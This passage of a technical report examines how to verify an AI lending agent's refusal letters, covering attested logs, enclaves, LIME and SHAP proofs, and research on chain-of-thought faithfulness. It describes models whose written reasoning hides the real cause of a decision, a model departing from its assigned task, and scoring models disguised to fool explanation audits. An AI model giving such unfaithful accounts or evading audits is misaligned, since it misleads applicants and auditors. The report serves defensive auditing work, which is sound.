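A simple chain of hashes is weaker. The log in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* reveals if an entry was edited or removed from the middle, but not if entries were deleted from the end, because nothing records how long the chain should be. If the lender deleted last week's failed letters, the rest of the chain would still be valid. A witness that kept the latest root and the number of entries would detect the deletion.

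The lender should also record each decision before acting on it. *Janus* (2026) makes an agent's action wait for its log entry, so a crash can't leave a completed action with no record. But it has no independent witnesses or public anchoring of the log, and it can't detect a logger that an attacker controls.

An append-only log would stop the lender from hiding a report after publishing it. The 60 refusals would still be missing, because the lender never created reports for them.

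### Putting the credit file behind the enclave

The lender could give its enclave sole control of the credentials that the agent needs. This works well for actions such as paying out money, where a bank can insist on a signature from the enclave. It is less useful for refusals, because the lender can refuse a loan by simply not paying it. A better place for the control is therefore a step that comes before the decision, such as opening the credit file:

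1. The enclave creates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key in its attestation report.
2. The credit agency verifies the report and registers the key.
3. The agency releases files only in response to requests signed with that key, and it keeps its own list of them.
4. The enclave records an outcome for every file: a loan, a withdrawal, or a refusal with a checked letter.
5. An auditor compares the outcomes with the agency's list.

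The enclave's counter is now useful because any assessment that uses a credit file has to start inside the enclave. If the lender opens a file and then switches the enclave off, the agency's list will include an applicant with no outcome.

The lender could still get files from another agency, refuse people without looking at their files, or discourage them by phone before they apply. Zhao accepts that even an independent record can't show that every action went through a recorded path. Test applications from people working with the auditor could uncover some of these cases.

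### A false income figure

Applicant C earns £2,500 a month and pays £920 on her debts, which gives a debt ratio of 36.8%. The lender's agent takes her income from a data supplier that lists it as £2,000. The agent calculates a ratio of 46% and refuses her in a letter that cites the 40% limit. The clause check receives the same £2,000, also calculates 46% and passes the letter. The report is valid, although C's real income would have put her below the limit.

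The commitment protects C only where she has her own copy of the input, such as her application form. She never saw the supplier's figure, so her verifier has nothing to compare with the enclave's copy. The verdict should therefore include the figures the check used, so that C can at least see the £2,000 and object. The commitment doesn't protect against a false figure that C herself put on the form, because both copies would contain it.

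The error may also come from another program. Zhou analyses chains of agents in which each agent works on the previous one's output. If nobody can verify one agent's output, re-running the later agents shows only that they correctly processed what they received. The same applies to the lender's clause check if it uses a score from an unverified server.

Signed data sources are the best available defence against invented figures. C's payroll company could sign a statement that she earned £2,500 in September, and the enclave could reject any income figure without such a signature. The lender could still submit a genuine statement from before C's last pay rise, so the program also needs to check the date. The contract should name the acceptable sources.

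A current, signed record can still be wrong. The credit agency that attributed another person's default to applicant B would have signed that mistake. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent records, treats a record's protection against changes as independent of its correctness. For example, the calculation from £2,000 is wrong despite being attested, while a handwritten note of C's real income would be correct without any protection. The survey found no mention of tamper-evidence, signing or attestation in the descriptions of the monitoring systems it compared, so many operators would have to add protection before they could rule out later changes.

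The contract should give applicants a way to correct the inputs. When C proves her income, the lender should repeat both the decision and the clause check. If the lender corrected only the figure in the letter, she would still be refused even though her ratio of 36.8% is below the 40% limit.

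## Proving that a computed explanation came from the model

Premise 5 requires the explanation to state correctly what produced the decision. This is easiest to test when a defined algorithm produces the explanation, because a program can run the same algorithm and compare the results. The lender can compute explanations of its scoring model with such an algorithm.

### A letter that cites the wrong factor

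Suppose the lender's scoring model is this formula:

score = 0.20 − 2 × (debt ratio − 0.40) − 0.25 × postcode flag

The lender approves applications that score 0 or above. The flag is 1 for postcodes on the lender's list of risky areas and 0 for all others. A has recently moved into a flagged postcode.

| Application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A as she applied: debt ratio 46%, flag 1 | −0.17 | Refusal |
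| A without the postcode flag | 0.08 | Approval |
| A with a debt ratio of 40% | −0.05 | Refusal |

The agent's letter cites a debt ratio of 46% against a limit of 40%. It passes a check of form because it gives a specific reason and the ratio is right, but it breaches part (d) of the clause because A would still have been refused at 40%. The formula has no 40% limit. It allows a debt ratio of up to 50% for applicants outside the flagged postcodes and up to 37.5% for those inside them. The letter also breaches part (c) if the contract compares A with an applicant who has a 40% debt ratio and no postcode flag, because on that comparison her debt lowered her score by 0.12 and her postcode lowered it by 0.25.

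An enclave that holds the scoring model can find this out and keep the formula secret:

1. The program hashes the scoring model and confirms that the hash matches the one the verifier already has.
2. It scores A's application and confirms the refusal.
3. It changes one factor at a time and scores the application again.
4. It compares the factor that took off the most with the reason code in the letter.
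5. It includes the model's hash and the verdict in the commitment *d* and requests the attestation report.

The verdict could read "stated reason: debt; largest factor: postcode; failed". It should not include the three scores, because A knows her own debt ratio and postcode and could work out from the scores that the flag lowers a score by 0.25 and each percentage point of debt lowers it by 0.02, which is the whole formula. Verdicts without scores reveal much less, although someone who collected many of them could still narrow the formula down.

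### How LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals work

Many scoring models have dozens of inputs and no formula that a person could read. Researchers have developed general methods for explaining such models that only require running them on different inputs.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates a complicated model *f* near one application *x* with a simple weighted sum *g*. LIME generates variants *z* of the application, runs *f* on each, and chooses the *g* that minimises

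Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*), where π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

The squared term measures how far *g* is from *f*. The weight π(*z*) gives more influence to variants close to *x*. *D* is the distance from *x*, and σ sets how fast the influence fades with distance. Ω(*g*) penalises explanations with too many factors. The factors with the largest weights in *g* become the explanation.

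For the lender's formula, LIME would give debt a weight of about −2 and the postcode about −0.25, and so rank debt first. But −2 is the effect of raising the debt ratio from 0% to 100%. If the developer measures debt in steps of 10 percentage points, its weight becomes −0.20 and the postcode ranks first.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It adds the factors one by one, in every possible order, and averages the change in the score that each factor causes:

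φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|!] × [*f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*)]

*F* is the set of all factors, the sum runs over every set *S* that lacks factor *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the expected score when only the factors in *S* are known. The contributions add up to the difference between A's score and the average score. Lundberg and Lee show that only one attribution of this kind has this property and two other desirable ones. That attribution is unique only after someone has chosen how to fill in the unknown factors, usually with values from a reference group.

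For a weighted sum with independent factors, the formula reduces to φᵢ = *w*ᵢ × (*x*ᵢ − the reference group's mean). With invented reference groups, A's refusal has three different explanations:

| Reference group | Mean debt ratio | Share with flag | Debt's contribution | Postcode's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 38% | 10% | −0.16 | −0.225 |
| Approved applicants | 30% | 4% | −0.32 | −0.24 |
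| Applicants in flagged postcodes | 42% | 100% | −0.08 | 0 |

All three rows are correct SHAP values, so the main reason again depends on which group A is compared with. A comparison with approved applicants would support the lender's letter, while a comparison with A's neighbours would completely hide the postcode's effect.

For counterfactual explanations, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) searches for the changed application *x*′ that is closest to *x* and reverses the decision, by solving

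min over *x*′, max over λ: λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *y*′ is the desired result and *d* is the distance between the real and the changed application. The search raises λ until *f*(*x*′) is close enough to *y*′. The paper suggests dividing the change in each factor by that factor's median absolute deviation, which measures how much the factor typically varies.

A has two counterfactuals that change a single factor, one with an unflagged postcode and one with a debt ratio of 37.5%. Which change is smaller depends on how each factor is scaled. If debt has a median absolute deviation of 0.08, the debt change has a distance of 1.06. The flag's median absolute deviation is zero because most applicants have no flag, so the programmer needs another scale for it. With a scale of 1, the postcode change has a distance of 1 and is smaller. With the flag's standard deviation of 0.3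 as the scale, its distance is 3.3 and the debt change is smaller.

The paper tested its method on a small neural network that predicted law students' grades. With an unsuitable distance measure, the search produced impossible earlier grades, such as an average of −1.6. It also changed Black students' race to white, which exposed the network's bias. The paper warns that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. Likewise, A can truthfully be told that 37.5% would have been enough, but that doesn't show that her postcode played no part.

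### A proof that LIME ran correctly

*ExpProof* applies its zero-knowledge proofs to LIME in four steps:

1. Before any customer applies, the bank publishes commitments to the model's weights and to a secret random number. The model's architecture is public, and LIME's settings are either public or part of the commitment.
2. The customer sends her application and a random number of her own. LIME's variants depend on both numbers, so neither side can pick a convenient sample.
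3. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof.
4. The customer checks the proof against the commitments.

The proof shows that the committed model made the decision and scored every variant, that the variants came from the agreed random numbers, and that LIME's weights are close to the best fit. Solving LIME's fitting problem inside a proof would be slow, so the bank solves it outside and proves a limit on the remaining error, which is much easier to check.

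The experiments used neural networks with two layers of 16 units and random forests of five or six decision trees. They covered three datasets with 14 to 23 inputs, two of them about credit. These are the results for the version of LIME that the paper considers most practical, with 300 variants per explanation:

| Model | Method | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
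| Neural network | LIME | 1.17 min | 0.11 s | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network | BorderLIME | 4.85 min | 0.30 s | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest | LIME | 2.02 min | 0.14 s | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest | BorderLIME | 8.46 min | 0.44 s | 17.25 KB |

BorderLIME first finds the nearest point where the decision changes and explains the model there. This helps when an applicant is so far from the threshold that all of LIME's variants get the same decision. The maximum proof time the paper highlights, 1.5 minutes, applies only to neural networks with ordinary LIME. Explanations matched the models better with 5,000 variants, but the reported proof times are for 300.

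### A TEE doing the same job

There seem to be no published timings for LIME inside a TEE, but the time can be roughly estimated. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 variants of an input to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. The 34% slowdown that Jin and colleagues measured for their guardrail would raise this to about four seconds, and the attestation report would add a tenth of a second. For 1,000 refusals, the enclave would need a little over an hour, compared with about 34 hours for proofs with a much smaller forest.

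Even the slower method meets the lender's 24-hour deadline, so for a small scoring model the choice depends mainly on what A's verifier is willing to trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier has to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but not the hardware, so the lender can produce proofs on its own server. With a TEE, the verifier also has to trust the chip maker and whoever holds the machine, because a lender running the TEE on its own server might be able to extract the signing key. However, a TEE lets the lender use a larger model, more variants or SHAP without designing a new proof.

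If the lender keeps the scoring model on its own premises, it should use a proof like the one in *ExpProof*. If it runs the check in an independent cloud, a TEE is simpler. The enclave should then derive LIME's random numbers from the verifier's nonce, because a lender that chose them could rerun LIME until debt ranked first.

### How a correct calculation can mislead

Both methods show that the agreed algorithm ran on the committed model, but the resulting explanation may still be misleading. One cause is random sampling, which LIME uses. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

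Deliberate manipulation is a more serious problem. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, built a program to search for simple rules that reproduce an unfair model's decisions but look fairer. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. A model that predicted incomes from US census data had a gap of 0.13 between men and women. The program found rules that agreed with 91% of the model's decisions and had a gap of 0.058. On data about reoffending, the best rules agreed with only 75% of decisions.

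Explaining decisions one at a time made the deception easier. The census test included 2,634 women whom the model had rejected and who, compared with similar people, had been treated unfairly. For each of them, the program found rules that gave the same rejection but had no measured unfairness. A later paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji et al., 2021), showed that such rules also work for people and models they were not made for, which makes the deception hard to detect.

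A contract can prevent this by specifying how the lender computes its explanations. But the lender could then manipulate the model instead, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, demonstrated. LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial applications, which often look different from real ones. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell the two apart and built a disguised model *e* from a biased model *f* and a harmless model ψ:

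*e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks real, and ψ(*x*) otherwise

On a German credit dataset, the model *f* decided purely by gender. Once *f* was disguised, LIME ranked the size of the loan payments relative to income as the main reason for 91% of applicants, and SHAP did so for 85%. The disguise against LIME left every real decision unchanged, but the one against SHAP changed 20% of them, which a lender might find too costly.

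The lender could build a scoring model that uses the postcode for real applicants and only the debt ratio for artificial ones. An enclave would then sign the explanation "debt", and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm it, because the committed model did produce those scores. *ExpProof* acknowledges that it can't prevent this kind of manipulation and suggests adding a proof of how the lender trained the model.

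The simple test that removes A's postcode flag would probably expose the disguise. An applicant with a debt ratio of 46% and an unflagged postcode looks real, so the disguised model would treat her as one and approve her. The test is less reliable when there are dozens of related inputs, because changing one can create an impossible applicant, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years of credit history. *SHLIME* (2025) is a more recent attempt to defend LIME and SHAP against this attack, but a defence against one known disguise may not work against others.

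### Explanations between opposed parties

A lender may not need to manipulate anything. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that whoever provides an explanation has so many defensible choices that one of them will usually suit its interests. They give several examples:

- Four methods gave clearly different explanations of the same model's prediction for the same person.
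- Each person in the German credit data had more than 100 counterfactuals.
- Two models that agreed on 94% of their predictions had different SHAP explanations for a person about whom they agreed.

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan with twice the income, without mentioning that she would also have got it if she belonged to the favoured group.

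Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, but they expect much of their criticism not to apply to models simple enough to read, like the lender's formula. Even when several explanations are defensible, others are false. For example, the claim that a debt ratio of 40% would have been enough for A is false whichever explanation method is used, and a clause check can reject it without identifying the one correct explanation.

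Bordt and colleagues advise that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly. An auditor could do this inside a TEE without seeing the model. For example, the auditor's program could take every refused applicant with a flagged postcode, remove the flag and count the approvals. This would identify everyone in A's position, with a flagged postcode and a debt ratio above 37.5% but no higher than 50%. Bordt and colleagues caution that research is still needed to establish which legal requirements an examiner can assess this way.

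### More exact explanations

*Verified SHAP* (2026) presents a more reliable method, which computes exact SHAP values for neural networks or stops early and gives a range that is certain to contain the true value. A clause check could use these ranges to fail a letter only when another factor is certainly larger than the stated one. The paper calls the method a first step, although the method handles much larger problems than earlier exact methods. Exact values have no sampling error, but they still depend on the choice of reference group, so exact explanations can conflict, as the three explanations of A's refusal did.

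*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) describes a verifier that tests whether an attribution is close to the best possible one, instead of whether a particular program ran. The attribution concerns the influence of training data on a model, so it would not explain A's refusal. A similar test for LIME could show when a simple explanation fits the model badly, and Ribeiro and colleagues already suggested showing users an estimate of this fit. A good fit would not rule out fairwashing, since the misleading rules for the census data matched 91% of decisions.

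### What fixing and attesting the method achieves

The parties can prevent some of these problems by agreeing on the method before the first decision. The contract should specify the method and its version, the units, the reference data and the number of variants. The clause check should include a hash of all these settings in *d*.

| Problem | Does fixing and attesting the method solve it? |
|---|---|
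| The lender picks a method or reference group after seeing the result | Yes |
| The lender reruns LIME until it likes the answer | Yes, if the random numbers depend on the verifier's nonce |
| The lender explains a different model from the one that scored A | Yes, if the same program computes the score and the explanation |
| The result varies with the random sample | Only partly; more variants or an exact method help |
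| The agreed reference group favours the lender | No |
| The lender built the model to look innocent | No; an auditor has to test it on realistic applications or inspect it |
| The explanation names the postcode but not why the lender flagged it | No |

The choice of reference group matters most, because the lender will usually draft the contract and can test different groups on its old applications first. An audit firm or consumer organisation should choose the group instead, or the contract should require the explanation to name every factor whose removal would have reversed the decision. Under the second option, the letter to A would have to mention her postcode whichever group the lender chose.

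For a formula as short as the lender's, the clause check can recalculate the score with each factor changed, as in the test of A's letter, instead of using LIME or SHAP. The result will also be easier for A to understand.

All these methods explain only the score. If the language model refused an applicant whose score was 0.08, the clause check would detect the contradiction, but no analysis of the formula could explain the refusal.

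## Whether an agent's written reasoning shows why it decided

Applicant D has a debt ratio of 46% and lives outside the flagged postcodes. The lender's scoring model gives him 0.08, which qualifies him for approval, but the agent's language model refuses him. Just before its decision, it writes that debt payments take 46% of his income, that the limit is 40% and that the application therefore fails. The letter to D gives the same reason. Nobody can check this reason by recalculating the score, because the score supported approval. The only account of the refusal is the model's written reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought.

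A verifier could make four separate claims about that text:

| Claim | What an attestation report can support |
|---|---|
| This model produced the text | Yes, if the model runs in the enclave and the commitment covers its weights, its instructions and the text |
| The text came before the decision | Yes, if the program stores a hash of the text before it asks for the decision |
| Changing the text would change the decision | Not from a single run; the enclave would have to run experiments |
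| The text names every factor that mattered | No |

If an outside provider runs the model, the lender may not receive the original reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026) write in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that developers might withhold it because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. If the provider sends a summary, the lender's report shows only that the enclave received that summary.

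The enclave can show that the reasoning text came before the decision in the model's output, but not that the reasoning led to the decision. The model may have settled on a refusal before generating the first word. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps generating text long after its answer is fixed.

### Hints that models use and don't mention

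Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways in which written reasoning can mislead its reader, and each needs its own kind of test:

- The model settles on an answer and then produces plausible reasons for it. Researchers test for this by planting a cue in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.
- The model needs to generate text to reach its answer, but the words don't describe the computation. Researchers alter or remove steps and see whether performance drops as expected.
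- The exact wording carries information that a reader can't see. Researchers paraphrase the reasoning and see whether performance drops.

The best-known experiments add a hint to the prompt, typically a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model answers B with the hint and C without it, the hint affected the answer, and reasoning that doesn't mention it is incomplete. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* recounts two of these experiments, one by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and one by researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2025. Both found that models frequently based their answers on the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

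These experiments show that written reasoning doesn't always name every factor behind a decision. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose both the hint and the question. The title of a follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), indicates that the result depends on how the cue reaches the model. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) mention a training method that improved faithfulness by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 on a more general set of questions. They also searched ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour and found unfaithful reasoning without planting anything.

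Verification would be easier if a program could recognise unfaithful reasoning without an experiment designed for each case. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared several automatic measures with human labels on 633 pieces of reasoning from two open models. One measure removes individual steps and records how much the final answer shifts. Three of the measures were moderately informative when the model's answer was right, but none did detectably better than chance when it was wrong. A loan refusal can't be checked against a known correct answer, so D's verifier couldn't determine which of these results applied.

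Uncertainty may be a warning sign that an agent's written reasoning doesn't show why it decided. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that answers tended to be more uncertain when they depended on steps that shouldn't have supported them, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.88. This is only a tendency across many answers, and a model can be certain of a decision and still give the wrong reason for it.

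### Whether the decision depends on the text

In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, safe and unsafe requests for music playlists and inserted flawed steps halfway through its reasoning. The model quickly ignored the flawed steps in easy cases, but in hard cases they changed its internal state for much of the remaining reasoning. This difference partly follows from the design, because Li and colleagues counted a case as hard only if changing the text also changed the model's output.

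*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two other studies with a similar pattern, in which reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform well. This is unfavorable for D., because a language model can easily compare 46 with 40 and could probably write the sentence about his debt ratio without relying on it.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, measured how often an answer departs from the reasoning before it. They sampled 50 pieces of reasoning from each of two open models for each of 10 prompts per task. They then held each piece fixed and examined the answers that could follow it.

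The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities that the model gives its tokens. BEAVER keeps extending the most probable unfinished answer and applies a fixed test, such as a scan for insecure code, to each finished one. Let *S* be the total probability of the finished answers that pass and *V* the total for those that fail. Then

*S* ≤ P(pass) ≤ 1 − *V*

whatever the unexplored answers contain. In the paper's main experiments, a case counts as risky once *V* exceeds 10%.

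In the coding task, the reasoning often contained a safe draft of the code, but the final answer was still certified risky for 22% of these drafts on one model and 49% on the other. In the toxic-text task, the final answer was certified risky for only 5.8% and 3.0% of the pieces of reasoning in which the model decided to refuse. "Risky" means a substantial chance of a bad answer, not that most answers were bad. Ten prompts per task are too few to estimate a general rate.

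A loan decision is more like the refusals than the code because it is a single choice, whereas code has several lines in which a new mistake can appear. The lower figures may therefore be the better guide, although Wadhwa and colleagues didn't test decisions of this kind. For D, their measure would show nothing wrong because the reasoning ends in a refusal and the model refuses, but this agreement doesn't show that the reasoning produced the decision.

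### Reasoning that supports an answer without causing it

Written reasoning can also be judged by whether it logically supports the answer, but training doesn't always reward this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, trained a small model on computer-generated puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts and rules, such as "if Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, then Alice is a mammal", and the model has to pick which of several statements follows from them. The model received the same reward for any right answer in the required format, whether or not its derivation was sound.

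Models sometimes reach answers through flawed derivations. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) tested for this on several benchmarks, including one of medical questions. For each question, it sampled many solutions, took the majority answer and checked whether every step in the solutions that reached that answer followed from earlier steps. For DeepSeek R1-Distill 70B, no more than 44% of those solutions passed on any benchmark.

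This result concerns whether the stated reasons support the answer, but D disputes whether they are why the model refused him. "The ratio is 46%, the limit is 40%, so refuse" is logically sound if one accepts the limit, so it would pass an entailment check even if the model had refused D because of something else in his file.

Research on agents sometimes uses "faithful" in this other sense. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, call a step unfaithful if the task, the earlier steps and the available evidence don't support it well enough. Their rate of unfaithfulness is the share of steps with a support score Γ below a threshold ε:

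*U* = (1/*L*) × (number of steps *l* with Γ(*l*) < ε)

Here *L* is the number of steps. The system finds unsupported steps and repairs them before the agent acts, which could prevent many bad decisions. D's reasoning would score *U* = 0 if his payslips gave 46% and the agent's instructions stated the limit. A contract that asks for "faithful reasoning" therefore has to specify whether it means reasons that the evidence supports or reasons that produced the decision.

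An enclave could run a logic checker and sign its result, but someone must first translate the prose into logic. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) inspected 50 translated steps that had passed such a checker and judged 46 of the translations accurate. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) attempted the harder task of translating whole mathematical problems into formal statements. It estimates that only about 43% of the statements it could prove captured the original problem, though this rests on one person's review of 45 examples. Most of the others were true statements about something else, and an enclave's signature would make them look more relevant than they are.

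### What developers report about their newest models

Most of these experiments used small or older models. For the newest models, outsiders depend largely on the developers' own documents. These mostly discuss monitorability, which is how well a reader of the reasoning can detect bad behaviour. OpenAI reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, based largely on adversarial evaluations, and still calls preserving monitorability a core goal.

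Davies and Bearman collect similar statements from other developers. Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the company's past models, but that the model's reasoning remains legible and informative. Anthropic reports a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to control what its reasoning contains. In its audits, Anthropic also continues to find some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. A model would probably need to control its written reasoning to disguise its reasons deliberately, but having that ability doesn't make the reasoning false.

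According to Davies and Bearman, none of the three developers publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and their methods differ too much for a direct comparison, so the lender can't use published figures to choose the model with the most faithful reasoning. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared the spread of designs that could eventually make models' reasoning completely opaque. If the lender's contract relies on written reasoning, a model upgrade could make that reasoning less informative while the contract stays the same.

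### Running the agent again with a lower debt ratio

An enclave can run an experiment to investigate the cause of a refusal, then sign the result. It can't identify the cause from the record of a single refusal. Karvonen and colleagues' system, for example, runs a model 30 times on the same prompt, picks out a surprising behaviour, edits the prompt and runs the model again.

In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. It gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. With the two parameters renamed `a` and `b`, it made the error in 1 of 30. The program did the same thing in both versions, so the names must have misled the model.

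The lender's enclave could test D's letter in the same way. Suppose that he earns £2,500 a month and pays £1,150 on his debts.

1. The program starts 20 fresh copies of the agent with the same model, instructions and file. All 20 refuse D.
2. It lowers D's debt payments to £975, which brings his ratio down to 39%. It also recalculates his score, which rises from 0.08 to 0.22, so that the file doesn't contradict itself.
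3. It runs the agent 20 times on the edited file. All 20 runs end in a refusal.
4. It hashes the verifier's nonce, both files, the model, the instructions, the letter and all 40 decisions into the commitment *d* and requests the attestation report.

The verdict could read "stated reason: debt; refusals 20 of 20 at 46%, 20 of 20 at 39%; failed". If the agent would approve D even half the time at the lower ratio, the chance of 20 refusals in a row would be about one in a million. The verifier can be 95% confident that the agent would approve fewer than 14% of such applications. D would conclude from his letter that he should pay off some debt and apply again, but the test shows that this would almost certainly fail.

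The first 20 runs are necessary for comparison. If the agent had refused the original file only 11 times out of 20, D's refusal would have been largely chance, and no reason in the file would fully explain it. Models can also react to trivial changes. Karvonen and colleagues saw the main character in a story change from "Sarah" to "Anna" after minor rewording of the prompt. The program should therefore include a third batch that changes an irrelevant detail, such as the application's reference number.

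The contract also needs a rule for mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as having an effect if it changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change is at most 15. They exclude changes in between. The lender and its customers could adopt the same limits and send the unclear cases to a person.

Without the enclave, D would have to trust the lender's count. The lender could test a different model, use gentler instructions or discard unfavorable runs. The attestation report rules these out without revealing the agent's instructions, provided the program is sound and the hardware's protection held. As with LIME, the random choices should depend on the nonce, so that the lender can't repeat the test and send only the best result.

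If an outside provider runs the model, it might update the model between the refusal and the test. Running the test immediately after the refusal reduces that risk.

### Editing the reasoning instead of the file

Changing D's file shows whether his debt ratio affected the decision. To test whether the written reasoning also affected it, the enclave has to keep the file the same and change the text. It could replace the sentence about the 40% limit with "The ratio is acceptable" and let the model continue to its decision. If the model still refuses nearly every time, the original sentence probably didn't cause the refusal.

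The measurement in *BEAVER* suggests a way to run this test with less computation. If the lender requires the decision to be a single word, "approve" or "refuse", an enclave that holds the model can read the probability of each word directly instead of estimating it from 20 runs. This requires access to the model's probabilities, so Wadhwa and colleagues exclude models that customers can reach only through a provider's interface.

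Such a result is easy to misread. The model might correct an inserted sentence that conflicts with the file, which would look the same as the reasoning having no effect. Inserted text may also be unlike what the model would write, so its reaction may be weak evidence of how it normally decides. For a dispute about D's letter, editing the file is more useful, because part (d) of the clause concerns how the agent reached its decision, not whether its notes played a role.

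### What 20 refusals leave open

The test on D's debt ratio counts strongly against the claim that a lower ratio would have helped him. It doesn't show that the agent ignored his debt. Suppose his file also contains a note that he works on a fixed-term contract. The agent might refuse people because of such a note, or it might refuse anyone who has either the note or a high debt ratio. More batches of 20 would distinguish these possibilities:

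| Debt ratio | Contract note | Refusals if only the note matters | Refusals if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | Present | 20 | 20 |
| 39% | Present | 20 | 20 |
| 46% | Removed | 1 | 20 |
| 39% | Removed | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows are the same in both cases, so the original test can't distinguish them. If only the note matters, the letter is false. If either is enough for a refusal, the letter gives a genuine reason but leaves out the other. The clause check should therefore also remove the other suspected factors while leaving the debt ratio at 46%.

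Someone has to suspect the contract note first, unless the program removes every field in turn, which would take 300 runs for a file with 15 fields. Chantasantitam and colleagues' protected system averaged about five seconds per question over a session of 50 questions. At that speed, the 300 runs would take about 26 minutes. Testing every pair of fields would take 2,100 runs and about three hours, and testing every combination would take more than five weeks, long past the deadline for the letter. So the verifier can get evidence about particular omissions but can't confirm that the reasoning names every factor.

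The agent might react to something that isn't a single removable field, such as D's writing style or the combination of his job and age. A second language model could look for such causes in D's file. Karvonen and colleagues use one to propose and run 5 to 15 edits for each surprising behaviour, at a cost of $1–2. They warn that the resulting explanations are often partly wrong or incomplete, and they rely only on the measured effect of each edit. The lender's report should do the same.

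Edits can also change more than intended. Lower debt payments leave D with more money each month, and the agent might react to that instead. A debt ratio of 39% might look odd next to bank statements that still show the old payments. A program can keep structured fields consistent, but free text and scanned documents are much harder to adjust.

The 40 runs show how the agent tends to treat D's file, but they don't reconstruct the run that led to his refusal. This hardly matters if the agent refuses every time, but if its decisions vary, the refusal may have come from a rare line of reasoning that doesn't appear in any of the 40 runs.

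### Why the reasoning is still worth keeping

Davies and Bearman consider reading a model's reasoning one of the most valuable ways to monitor advanced AI, despite the evidence that this reasoning can be unfaithful. They cite OpenAI's view that its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running. A monitor can be useful even if it catches only some cases, but part (d) of the lender's clause promises every applicant a true explanation.

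In a dispute, the agent's written reasoning is likely to be more useful against the lender than for it. If the reasoning had mentioned D's fixed-term contract and the letter had mentioned only his debt, that contradiction would be a good reason to investigate and would show which field to remove first. Reasoning that agrees with the letter is much weaker evidence, because the same tendency to cite debt could have produced both.

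The enclave should therefore include a hash of the reasoning in *d* and keep an encrypted copy for the auditor. The auditor also needs the agent's instructions. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested older models on tasks that required faithfulness to a source document. In 65.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. A reader who saw only the reasoning would find it responsible and wouldn't realise that the model had replaced its assigned task. GPT-4o most often failed by departing from the source without mentioning it. DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful in 81.3% of cases.

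The lender shouldn't require the agent's reasoning to pass the clause check. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in training can teach a model to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour. A program that rejects every draft whose reasoning mentions a postcode could have a similar effect, because only drafts that don't mention one would pass.

### Signing the output of an interpretability tool

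Another approach is to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it works, instead of its text. An enclave that holds the model could run an interpretability tool on the activations from D's actual refusal and sign the results. Unlike a rerun, this would be evidence about the decision itself. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published work on verbalizable internal representations, which are internal states that a model can put into words. A reliable way to read such states could show that the model internally represented D's contract even though its reasoning never mentioned it.

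Li and colleagues used a simple form of this idea. They averaged the model's activations on unsafe requests and on safe ones, and took the difference as a direction *v* that represents safety. For each step *s* of the reasoning, with average activation *h*ₛ, they calculated

αₛ = cos(*h*ₛ, *v*)

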